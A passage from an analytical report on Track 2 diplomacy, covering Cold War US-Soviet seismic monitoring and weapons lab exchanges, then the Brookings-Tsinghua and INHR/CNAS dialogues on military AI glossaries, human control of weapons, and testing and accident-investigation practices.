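- Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Academy of Sciences

Cochran told the Columbia interviewers that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. The resolution shows that Velikhov did get permission from at least the party leadership, but it fits Cochran's memory that he invited the Americans first and got approval afterwards.

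Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that the Soviet military was "strongly against" the project and that, to satisfy the military, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to turn the monitors off if Soviet testing resumed. In July 1986 Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Soviet officials might not want Americans to measure their blasts precisely. Precise measurements would reveal how powerful the warheads were. Sokolov, the defense minister, signed the memo, which suggests that the military could accept the project on these terms or that he did not want to defy Gorbachev.

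NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that in February 1987, when the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, it ordered the Americans to keep their equipment off for at least three days. So the military kept the stations from recording the kind of explosion they were there to detect.

The project showed that the very secretive Soviet government would let foreign scientists put instruments less than 200 kilometers from its main test site. In September 1987 the scientists measured how well the stations worked by setting off three large chemical explosions. They could not use the stations to measure a warhead test while the power was off. This was less of a problem for verifying a total test ban, because a government that suddenly ordered monitors to shut down would reveal that it planned to test. It mattered more for the other purpose in the council's report, improving estimates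 of how powerful Soviet tests were.

The project also had an effect in Washington. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first measurements, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to US tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union kept up its own halt. Congress ordered an end to testing in 1992, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, though it has not come into force. Von Hippel and colleagues link these events to the seismic project. Two of them organized the project, so they are not neutral, and the end of the Cold War had made a halt much easier by 1992. But the House voted so soon after the first measurements that a connection between the project and that vote is credible.

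The American defense establishment was no more welcoming than the Soviet one. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) in October that US officials kept Soviet scientists away from the American sites because the scientists did not represent their government. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, demanded that they visit Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, as a condition of their visas, to hear about a rival method called CORRTEX. Engineers using CORRTEX put a cable in a hole beside the bomb and time the shock wave as it travels along the cable. This measures the force of an announced test but cannot reveal a secret one, because nobody would know where to drill. The Soviet scientists eventually got their visas. In 1988 the two governments used CORRTEX at each other's test sites, with the weapons laboratories in charge.

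Outsiders started the exchanges, and the laboratories then took them over. Cochran says that once the American and Russian weapons scientists dealt with each other directly, his group was "no longer needed". He does not seem to regret it, and the results were larger than anything his group could have arranged. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet nuclear weapons scientist whom none of the Americans knew, attended the May 1986 meeting but did not speak. He took part in the 1988 experiment, and in October 1991 he came to a workshop in Washington organized by the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists. There the physicist Thomas Neff talked to him about turning uranium from Russian warheads into fuel for American power plants. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy the next year. Under the agreement that followed, Russia and the United States turned 500 metric tons of bomb-grade uranium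 into reactor fuel between 1993 and 2013.

Insiders could also refuse to open sites to foreign scientists. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a missile defense test range where the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had lasers able to attack satellites. The Central Committee turned him down within a week. According to Hoffman, its staff had warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took a group there in 1989, von Hippel found the kind of lasers that anyone could buy in the West. By hiding this weakness for two years, the Soviet Union had left the Pentagon's exaggeration uncorrected.

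The party wanted publicity in return for its permission. In the same resolution that approved the seismometers, it told its propaganda department to publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and to show one of the stations on television. Critics who thought that Western scientists were serving Soviet purposes had a point here, but the publicity did not make the seismic data less useful.

*The paradox of state strength* (2009) helps explain why so few people could achieve so much. Disarmament advocates considerably influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defense in the 1980s. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, they could campaign more freely but were less effective. In a highly centralized state, it may be enough to convince one person whom the leader trusts. That would also be true of China today if foreign scientists could find such a person and he were willing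 to take the risk.

### The academies' committees

Velikhov became a useful contact gradually, and some of his American relationships came from a standing committee. The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980 to talk with the Soviet Academy. The two groups met from June 1981, and Velikhov took over as chair of the Soviet group in 1982.

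The National Academy of Sciences' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* describes the committee's members as scientists and experts on policy and military affairs. Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired the committee for years, was a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Richard Garwin designed the first full-scale hydrogen device in the early 1950s. William Burns, a member in the 1990s, was a retired US Army major general. None of them represented the armed forces, but together they knew a good deal about which weapons could be built and what commanders would accept.

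In early 1983 Garwin and Velikhov discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. In the Pugwash meetings and a related study group, they had also discussed cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000, when the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States about 20,000. Garwin could judge whether a limit on weapons made technical sense, and Velikhov could take the answer to the Central Committee, though a scientist without their background could have proposed the same numbers.

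In 1987 Soviet leaders insisted that they would make deep nuclear cuts only if the United States kept to the limits on missile defense. Velikhov had told Gorbachev privately that this condition was unnecessary. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, made the same argument publicly that February at a Moscow forum Velikhov had organized. Von Hippel and colleagues write that nobody replied effectively, and they believe Sakharov helped persuade the Politburo to drop the condition. Retired generals also attended the forums that week.

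The committee started a similar dialogue with China in 1988 and one with India in 1998. The National Academies say that technical, military and policy experts take part, and that the agendas include subjects too sensitive for official channels. The committee still chooses similar kinds of members. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* lists Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control and deputy secretary general of NATO, as vice chair.

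The committee's direct achievements are harder to identify than the opportunities it created. The National Academies describe its goals as informing policymakers, offering options and laying the foundations for cooperation. Its discussions are private, so outsiders can check little. It probably helped most by keeping people in touch for years, which let them act quickly when a leader like Gorbachev came to power. Any dialogue that meets regularly, including IDAIS, has this advantage, but the participants in IDAIS would have less to offer a defense ministry.

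### Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The talks with China went further in the 1990s, when the weapons laboratories themselves took part. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy, which owns the US laboratories, to establish scientific contacts with China's laboratories, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia took part for the United States. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, according to *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999). The scientists worked on ways to carry out and verify arms control treaties.

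Weapons scientists could learn things from such contacts that other visitors would have missed. Americans from the weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site, according to the American Foreign Service Association. Details they learned there about the rock and tunnel depth later allowed the United States to estimate the force of Chinese tests more precisely. In return, the Americans offered methods for guarding and counting nuclear material and for monitoring arms control. A US scientist who had twice visited the Chinese weapons academy wrote for the Arms Control Association that the Chinese hosts were, if anything, more open than American hosts were with Chinese visitors.

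On 25 May 1999, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information about seven US warheads, including the W88 used on the Trident II submarine missile, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service summary of the case. China denied it. The Cox Report also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls during the exchanges, and the US government suspended the program.

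The evidence that the exchanges leaked anything is weak, which is a separate question from whether China spied. Marco Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, wrote in the abstract of his paper that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning and that the program's benefits to US security were only starting to appear. He had an interest in defending his own laboratory's work, but Panofsky and others joined him in writing a critique of the Cox report, titled *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The Arms Control Association reported that some members of Cox's own committee also criticized the report. The FBI's case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist it had investigated over the W88, collapsed in 2000, but none of this revived the exchanges.

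The scientists' knowledge made the exchanges worthwhile but also easy to attack. Unlike an astronomer, a weapons designer who traveled to China could be accused of handing over a warhead design, and he could not prove that he hadn't. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found a similar difficulty in US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. The more complex a safety technology is, the more closely the two sides have to work together, and the more they risk revealing about their own systems. Ding extends this lesson to AI, and it would apply especially to military AI. Two armed forces could agree fairly easily that a person must approve each strike, but to help each other test whether a targeting system waits for that approval, they might have to show how it works.

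Fifteen years after the Cox Report, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) found that even talking about resuming the laboratory exchanges was still sensitive.

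## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its retired officers

In October 2019, twenty years after the United States suspended its exchanges with China's weapons laboratories, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) opened a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Its participants included people who had worked for the Pentagon or for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The dialogue started with weapons, whereas the IDAIS scientists mostly avoided discussing armed forces. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

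### Origins, money and meeting places

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traces the dialogue to a session on AI at a security forum in July 2019. In the webinar transcript *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (Brookings, 2025), she recalled that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS at the time. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) name Fu and John Allen, a retired American officer who was then president of Brookings, as the founders.

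Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said in the webinar that talk of an AI arms race had grown after a computer program beat the best human players of Go. He and his colleagues feared that each government would build up military AI without understanding what the other intended. They invited only two countries because, as he saw it, norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then reached other countries.

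The Berggruen Institute and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Berggruen later co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and Fu signed three of the IDAIS statements, so the two series share a backer and a senior participant.

The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. They met in Munich in February of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in between in Bali (CISS, 2024) and Dubai (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks the privacy and the dinners helped.

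The dialogue has continued under Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, though Xiao said in the webinar that each new set of sanctions made the meetings harder. Official military channels were more fragile. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled planned talks between commanders and between defense officials, and the two governments agreed to resume them only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

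### Participants with a military past

Allen is the most senior former officer either side has named. He was a four-star Marine general who commanded the allied forces in Afghanistan, although Xiao and Zhu call him an admiral. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American delegation by January 2025, is a civilian. He had been the Biden administration's under secretary of defense for policy until 2023, so his knowledge of the Pentagon's policy office was recent.

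Two other Americans had worked closer to the technology. Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, chaired a session with Xiao in Munich, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force officer who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the hypothetical crises that the teams discussed.

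CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has the fullest list for the Chinese side, naming the 14 members of a working group on terminology. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels, a rank between colonel and major general, and both had held academic posts at the PLA's National Defense University. Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin were still professors at the National University of Defense Technology, another PLA institution, where they presumably met serving officers at work. The list does not show whether either of them holds a rank. The usual description of the dialogue as one among retired people therefore only partly fits the Chinese team.

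Members of the working group did not necessarily attend its meetings. Xiao said that CISS draws on more than 20 experts, who may not come every time but contribute in other ways. In the webinar, Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese experts, thanked a "senior counsel" for supplying good cases to discuss. Lu may well have said "senior colonel", since Brookings warns that software made the transcript.

Most of the other names remain undisclosed. Brookings credits its glossary to "the U.S. experts involved" without naming them. CISS reported nearly 40 participants in Munich in 2025 and more than 40 in 2026, but in 2025 it named only session chairs and speakers. Xiao and Zhu also say that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, without saying which ones. If serving officials attended, some rounds were closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2, and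 either defense ministry may know more about the talks than the published lists suggest. However, when CISS names ministries that commission its research, it mentions foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

### Why serving officers stay away

Congress set the main American limit on military contacts with China in 1999, a few months after the Cox Report on Chinese espionage. Section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2000 bars the defense secretary from authorizing contacts between US forces and PLA representatives that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. The subjects include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, advanced joint combat, experiments related to new ways of fighting, and a catch-all for other advanced capabilities. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian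 work.

Section 1201 does not ban meetings, and the word "inappropriate" leaves much to the secretary's judgment. A serving officer could explain a published Pentagon directive to Chinese colleagues but would have far more trouble describing how the Air Force found a fault in a targeting system, because military AI falls under several of the 12 subjects. The secretary must also tell Congress each year whether any contact broke the rule, which gives officials a reason to refuse doubtful cases. A retired officer no longer represents the armed forces, so the section does not stop him from going to Munich, but he must still keep the secrets he learned in uniform.

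China publishes no comparable list of forbidden subjects. The Central Military Commission manages the PLA's foreign relations through its Office for International Military Cooperation, and serving officers generally need approval before they travel abroad or meet foreign counterparts. Their superiors can withhold approval for reasons unrelated to the meeting, as happened with the cancellations of August 2022. These controls probably loosen when officers retire, but secrecy rules and party discipline still apply.

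During the webinar, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed. Schneider replied that she did not think anybody in the dialogue could "speak directly for either side's military". She added that the Pentagon had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. An American participant can therefore discuss Pentagon policy in detail by quoting it, but a retired Chinese officer has fewer public texts to quote and may have to choose between speaking vaguely and saying something he shouldn't.

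### The parallel glossaries

Early in the dialogue, each team wrote memos for the other about how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these the most useful of the early papers. He argued that if Americans believe Chinese engineers do not understand these failures, they will expect China to field unsafe systems quickly and will be tempted to cut corners themselves. Chinese planners could make the same mistake about Americans. A competent memo from the other side corrects the mistake and so removes that reason to rush.

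The teams then discovered that they were using the same words for different things, and in 2023 the Chinese side had a working group on terminology. Xiao said her team was encouraged by an earlier glossary of nuclear terms, which took the five recognized nuclear powers ten years to produce. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms", but the two sides can hardly have agreed on what the terms mean, because each wrote its own definitions. Brookings first published the American version, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024.

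Their entries on autonomous weapons differ most. The American text repeats the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Chinese text takes its categories from a paper that China gave to a United Nations group in 2022 and divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

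- It can kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it during the entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

Suppose a soldier launches a drone that circles for an hour, chooses a radar station and dives into it, and that the soldier can call it back at any moment. Under the American definition, this is an autonomous weapon even though he can override it. Under the Chinese definition, it is not unacceptable because he can stop it, so China could field it while supporting a ban on unacceptable weapons. If the soldier cannot call the drone back, but it attacks only radars and learns nothing new, it still lacks two of the five features that a weapon must have to be unacceptable. It is not acceptable either, since an acceptable weapon must allow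 human intervention at any time. Two diplomats could agree to "ban unacceptable autonomous weapons" and have quite different ideas of what their armies had given up. On the Chinese reading, the ban might require armies to give up nothing, as it is hard to imagine a commander who would want a weapon with all five features.

The two texts also define human control differently. According to the Chinese glossary, "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase and not an official military term. The glossary takes it to mean that a person confirms the target and the strike at critical points in the mission. The American entry also requires that the operator know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It further requires work that starts years before the mission, because engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control and the military must have trained the people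 who use it.

Some entries probably owe much to the members with PLA experience. The Chinese authors found no exact equivalent for the American "decision point", a moment when a commander expects to have to make a key choice. They write that the nearest equivalent is the process in which a commander receives an order, works out what his superior intends, judges the situation and decides. American staff officers can mark a decision point in advance, and a planning program could prompt the commander when he reaches it. The Chinese description gives more weight to what a superior wants. A computer scientist would probably not have noticed this difference, but it matters to anyone trying to guess how a Chinese unit would use such a program.

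Xiao and Zhu report that after the exercise, the teams still could not agree on how to separate autonomy from intelligence. The Chinese glossary defines "intelligent weapons" separately, as weapons that use AI to help find, track and attack targets. The American entry under the same heading defines intelligence in unmanned systems as a kind of autonomous capability. A rule about autonomous weapons might therefore leave out some weapons that Chinese officers call intelligent.

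Both sides have since added terms for larger dangers. In 2025 they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Under the American definition, a catastrophe must permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use. An AI mistake that destroyed one large city would fall below that threshold. It could count as an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which the American experts define partly by whether governments can still tell which of their own actions will make matters worse.

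### What each side proposed

According to Brookings, the two teams had agreed on several points by the spring of 2024. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should be used in line with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that people should oversee these weapons appropriately, and that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle that November, but that alone does not show that they got it from the dialogue.

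The participants wrote separately about other military uses, even when they published together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, proposed a framework, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao of CISS and Xiao each replied. None of the four is a retired officer. Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may start because a machine fails or because a government uses one recklessly. As governments cannot regulate every possible cause, she suggests ranking them by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios in which a system could cause trouble, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She admits that there is no accepted method for calculating the probabilities. Sun would begin with technology close to use and keep watching the rest, in case something immature develops suddenly.

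Kahl thought that a limit on military AI would be hard to verify, because a drone with AI looks like one without it and a closer inspection could expose the inspected country's secrets. He therefore preferred steps that neither side would regret even if no treaty followed.

The June 2026 paper came out after Trump and Xi agreed in May to start official talks on AI. Five members of the Chinese team wrote it without Brookings. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the essay on armed forces, and Sun wrote about wider cooperation.

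| Subject | Kahl | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Announce exercises that use AI-enabled systems and share safety lessons afterwards | Sun: announce deployments and report after operations |
| Accidents | Agree on types of failure and on how to communicate when a system has unintended effects | Qi: open a channel for checking whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading |
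| Human control | Require a person to authorize any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime | Sun: keep people in charge of nuclear command and target identification, but allow more automation in reconnaissance and logistics |
| Testing | Exchange principles and documents, without code | Qi: perhaps share some test practices in the future |
| Nuclear command and control | Promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's systems | Sun: persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control, and agree on which uses of AI to rule out |

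Most of these are confidence-building measures, and the lists overlap considerably. Qi's channel is the most practical idea on the Chinese side. Each message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure the sender was about who caused it, any signs of fakery and what the sender had done to contain it. The two sides could assign blame later. But the channel would need serving officers, or people in constant touch with them, at both ends, because nobody else would know within an hour or two whether a system had malfunctioned.

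The contributors differ more about timing. Kahl thought that the two governments should look for military measures despite their rivalry. Xiao wanted to rebuild basic trust first, and blamed much of the mistrust on American export controls and technology alliances. She suggested that each country identify the subjects too sensitive for cooperation and work together on less sensitive ones, such as principles for AI safety. Under that plan, either government could exclude most of military AI. Sun went further in his reply to Sisson, proposing joint crisis simulations and a list of forbidden military uses. But in the June 2026 paper he advised the governments to build on principles they already shared "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He also called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, and said that it might have benefits.

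Sun wrote that in many systems that supposedly keep a person in charge, the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. This weakens Kahl's proposal for peacetime encounters as much as it weakens any Chinese promise of human control. A pilot who has two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation to fire has legally authorized the shot, but a rival would learn little from knowing that he pressed the button.

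### What former officials can achieve

Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, says that both in government and after leaving it he met skeptics of Track 2 talks, who asked how people outside government could advance such discussions. A stronger version of their case than Hass gives is that a former under secretary cannot order anyone to announce an exercise, and a retired senior colonel cannot promise that the PLA will answer a hotline. Each side may also mistake the other's private opinion for a hint from its government, especially when some of the Chinese experts work for a military university.

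R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, answered in a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He granted the main point, that the participants are not the government and Track 2 can never claim better access than official talks. He said the dialogue is useful for its ideas, because officials have no time for 100 hours of dialogue or 50-page studies of every question and rely on outsiders who do. He compared it with a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity in which he had served, whose conclusions governments were just as free to ignore.

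Hass added that progress had been "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved ahead quickly. He thought the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 had gone badly for lack of preparation, and called them "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. This supports his view that someone should do the groundwork, but it also counts against the dialogue, which had held nine rounds by then, the last of them three months earlier. Brookings had written that the teams worked discreetly partly to prepare the governments for direct talks, but their work did not prevent the confusion in Geneva.

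Edelman's reply is convincing where officials lack ideas or vocabulary, since a negotiator could use the glossaries right away, but less convincing where they lack permission. Announcing military exercises in advance is a Cold War practice, so the Pentagon and the PLA do not need a think tank to suggest it. They need leaders who want it and commanders who will tolerate it. Retired officers might help by explaining what their former colleagues could accept, but the two teams have published no record of such advice.

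### The complaint that scientists are missing

Other critics object to the security specialists themselves. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* on the website China-US Focus, complained that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and that few were scientists or people from industry. They feared that such groups would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of safety. They argued that scientists would know which risks were real and could keep the discussion less political. Sun belongs to the CISS team himself, which makes the criticism more credible, but he and Xu Yanzi gave no figures.

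Most of the Chinese working group's 14 members study international relations, strategy or law. Only Xie has a listed post in a technical department, and he teaches at a PLA university, so excluding the military members would also have excluded the engineer. The organizers have brought in some people from industry. In Munich in 2025, Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired a session on ranking AI risks, though his job at Anthropic was geopolitics and security policy.

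The agenda has changed more than the membership. In the early rounds the experts discussed how weapons identify targets and what data to train them on. In 2026 they discussed loss of control over AI, the ranking of risks and misuse by non-state actors. IDAIS chose misuse by non-state actors as the subject of its London meeting two months later. Scientists would be useful for this newer agenda, as Xu and Sun said. But if the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue stops discussing weapons, its former officers will have less to contribute. No other regular forum described so far combines their experience with a Chinese team that includes PLA academics.

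### How far the work reaches the two militaries

Unlike the IDAIS texts, the glossaries and papers refer explicitly to military AI throughout. They also cover nuclear command and control, but include little on intelligence uses beyond reconnaissance for armed forces.

Neither government has adopted the glossaries. Brookings states that its definitions are not official and that official policy will supersede them. Two presidents endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear decisions, but the other proposals remain suggestions by named individuals.

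Qi writes that Track 2 talks between the two countries have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. He says the next step should be to bring their findings into military decision-making, which suggests this has seldom happened. The participants have not pointed to any order, purchase or test procedure that changed because of their work.

A glossary contains no commitments to verify. A Chinese officer can compare the American definition of an autonomous weapon with the Pentagon directive that contains it, but he cannot find out whether a squadron follows the directive. He would learn more from the test documents that Kahl wants to exchange. Under Section 1201, the defense secretary would decide whether American officers could discuss them with him.

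## Working through a military accident: the talks held in Thailand in 2024

While the Brookings–Tsinghua teams were comparing definitions, another group of Chinese, American and other experts was writing advice on how armed forces should test AI systems. Some of its members met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He and another participant described the group's work to a reporter in some detail, which is rare for talks of this kind.

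### Who convened the meeting

Brandi Vincent's DefenseScoop article, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, does not name the organizers. They were almost certainly INHR, an organization registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The two run a dialogue between American, Chinese and international delegations that deals mainly with the safety of military AI. According to INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, this dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand in May 2024, the same month and country as the talks Vincent reported. DefenseScoop's sources were planning to discuss AI and biological and chemical weapons next. CNAS also reposted the article with a note that Shanahan, one of the participants, is an adjunct senior fellow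 there. Neither organization has publicly confirmed the connection.

The series is separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and has different hosts. Founders Pledge, a charity that has supported both, lists a $100,000 grant for the Brookings talks in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, and a €115,000 grant for a session on AI and biology that INHR organized with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA).

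INHR and CNAS describe the members as retired generals, diplomats, subject specialists and businesspeople from 13 countries, including Russia and India. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) reports that earlier meetings also included former officials with intelligence backgrounds, but does not name them. None of the other AI dialogues described so far has reported including people with such backgrounds. They would be useful in discussing an accident because intelligence services would have to tell leaders whether a rival had fired on purpose.

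### The pilot nobody meant to kill

Shanahan and a former senior US official, who asked not to be named, gave their interviews before leaving for Thailand, so the exercise they described took place at an earlier meeting. According to the unnamed official, the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans used invented crises to show that principles would not help either military when something went wrong.

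In one role-play involving two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, a weapon belonging to one country hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The government that owns the weapon says it never intended the attack and that the algorithm made a mistake. The players soon recognized that nobody would believe this if the countries were the United States and China.

Suppose that Green-Land owned the weapon. It truthfully says that the killing was an accident, but a government that had ordered the killing would say the same, so Blue-Land learns nothing from the explanation. Green-Land could offer records of what the weapon's sensors detected and what its software computed, but it could have altered them, and unaltered records might reveal how far its sensors can see. Blue-Land would have more reason to trust evidence that existed before the accident, such as published test rules or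 a known history of similar faults, because Green-Land could not have invented it as an excuse. The unnamed official drew a similar lesson from the exercise, that a military cannot prove a killing was accidental unless it has already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness.

A promise of human control could even make matters worse, because if Green-Land had announced that a person approves every shot, Blue-Land would conclude that a person had approved this one.

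The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" and said they realized that they would have to go into detail. This is an American's interpretation of the Chinese reaction, but Chinese experts then stayed for nearly two years of work on testing, which supports it.

### Investigating the accident

Neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its armed forces. As an example, the official said China would probably not admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, after an accident of its own. The group therefore tried to write standards that each country could apply to itself. These would cover what counts as an incident (a death, or the loss of equipment ranging from a tank to a ship), how to find the cause, and how to keep the weapon out of the field until engineers have fixed it.

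Withdrawing the weapon would prevent a second accident while the first was still unexplained. It would also make the claim of an accident more believable, because the government would be giving up a useful weapon for six months. The rival would have to be able to see the withdrawal, though. Satellites could confirm that a class of robot ships had stayed in port, but not that an air force had removed a faulty targeting program from its drones.

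### How many accidents are acceptable

Another of the group's discussions, about acceptable error rates, became heated. A Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level", and the Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25 percent risk of an accident. According to the unnamed official, he asked what the consequence would be and suggested, "One dead American?" The official thought the participant might have been joking.

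The official did not say what the 75 percent was a percentage of, so its meaning is unclear. If a quarter of flights ended in an accident, a drone would have about a 6 percent chance of completing ten flights without one. Even if only one flight in a thousand ended in an accident, a drone would have a 63 percent chance of at least one accident in a thousand flights. Two negotiators who agreed on "99.9 percent safe" could still expect different numbers of accidents in a year unless they also agreed on what to count and how often the drones would fly.

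The remark also showed a conflict of interest in setting any such error rate. The country that fields the weapon chooses the rate, but in the role-play the person who dies is the other country's pilot. A commander who tests a weapon only for the safety of his own troops might accept a rate that his rival would find outrageous.

### What became of the standards

The experts had begun with common definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which they were working on when Shanahan joined in about 2020. He recalled that the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform". If a code required an army to withdraw a faulty "platform", one side might ground the aircraft while the other expected it to withdraw the software from every aircraft that used the software. The code was probably the draft that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue,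 a mediation organization in Geneva, published after two years of consultations among Chinese, American and other experts. Those experts also included former military and intelligence officials.

The Americans hoped to finalize the testing standards in Thailand. In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a white paper with 22 model practices, which CNAS summarized. An unsigned, undated text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), gives the practices in fuller wording. The role-play is a useful way to judge the practices.

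| Question after the pilot's death | What the practices advise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Had the military tested the weapon for this environment? | Test in conditions as close as possible to real operations, and again before moving the weapon somewhere different | How much testing is enough |
| Could the operator have stopped it? | Measure how well people can supervise the system under operational conditions | How much time an operator needs |
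| Had the software changed since the tests? | Take special care with weapons that continue to learn in service | Whether to field such weapons at all |
| How likely was an error? | For systems with generative AI, keep errors in weapon control within "negligible limits" and state those limits | The number |
| Who investigates? | Consider standards for "high consequence incidents", including whether to investigate beyond national jurisdiction | Any duty to admit foreign investigators |
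| When can the weapon return to service? | Consider procedures for repairing the fault | Any duty to withdraw it in the meantime |

The unnamed official had thought that the rules on investigation could be practical and help make weapons safer, but their wording is among the weakest in the standards. Governments "should consider establishing standards", which the experts suggested might cover which incidents to investigate, how to handle secret information, how to correct the fault and how much to disclose. The experts left those decisions to governments. They did not include the official's condition that a weapon stay out of service until it is fixed.

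The advice on openness may be more useful. The practices encourage governments to publish parts of their testing procedures, including how they judge the severity of possible accidents. A government that had done so would have some of the earlier evidence that Green-Land lacked. The practices also advise testers to look for catastrophic errors in "strategic command and control systems", which would presumably include nuclear ones. They do not address intelligence uses separately.

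Neither text reports that a government has adopted the practices. The experts advise governments to consider which practices could become part of a binding agreement and how to enforce it, so they did not regard their paper as one. Any influence on the American side would be hard to recognize. The American definition of human control in the Brookings glossary already calls for testing long before anyone uses a weapon, and the Pentagon could follow many of the 22 practices without having read them.

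The group has since spent much of its effort on biology. The working group from Thailand produced 20 recommendations. Fifteen organizations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosafety center and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS co-hosted the dialogue but does not endorse documents as an institution. The organizers arranged to launch the recommendations at the United Nations in Geneva on 12 December 2025, with Lt. Gen. R.S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India on the panel, according to INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025).

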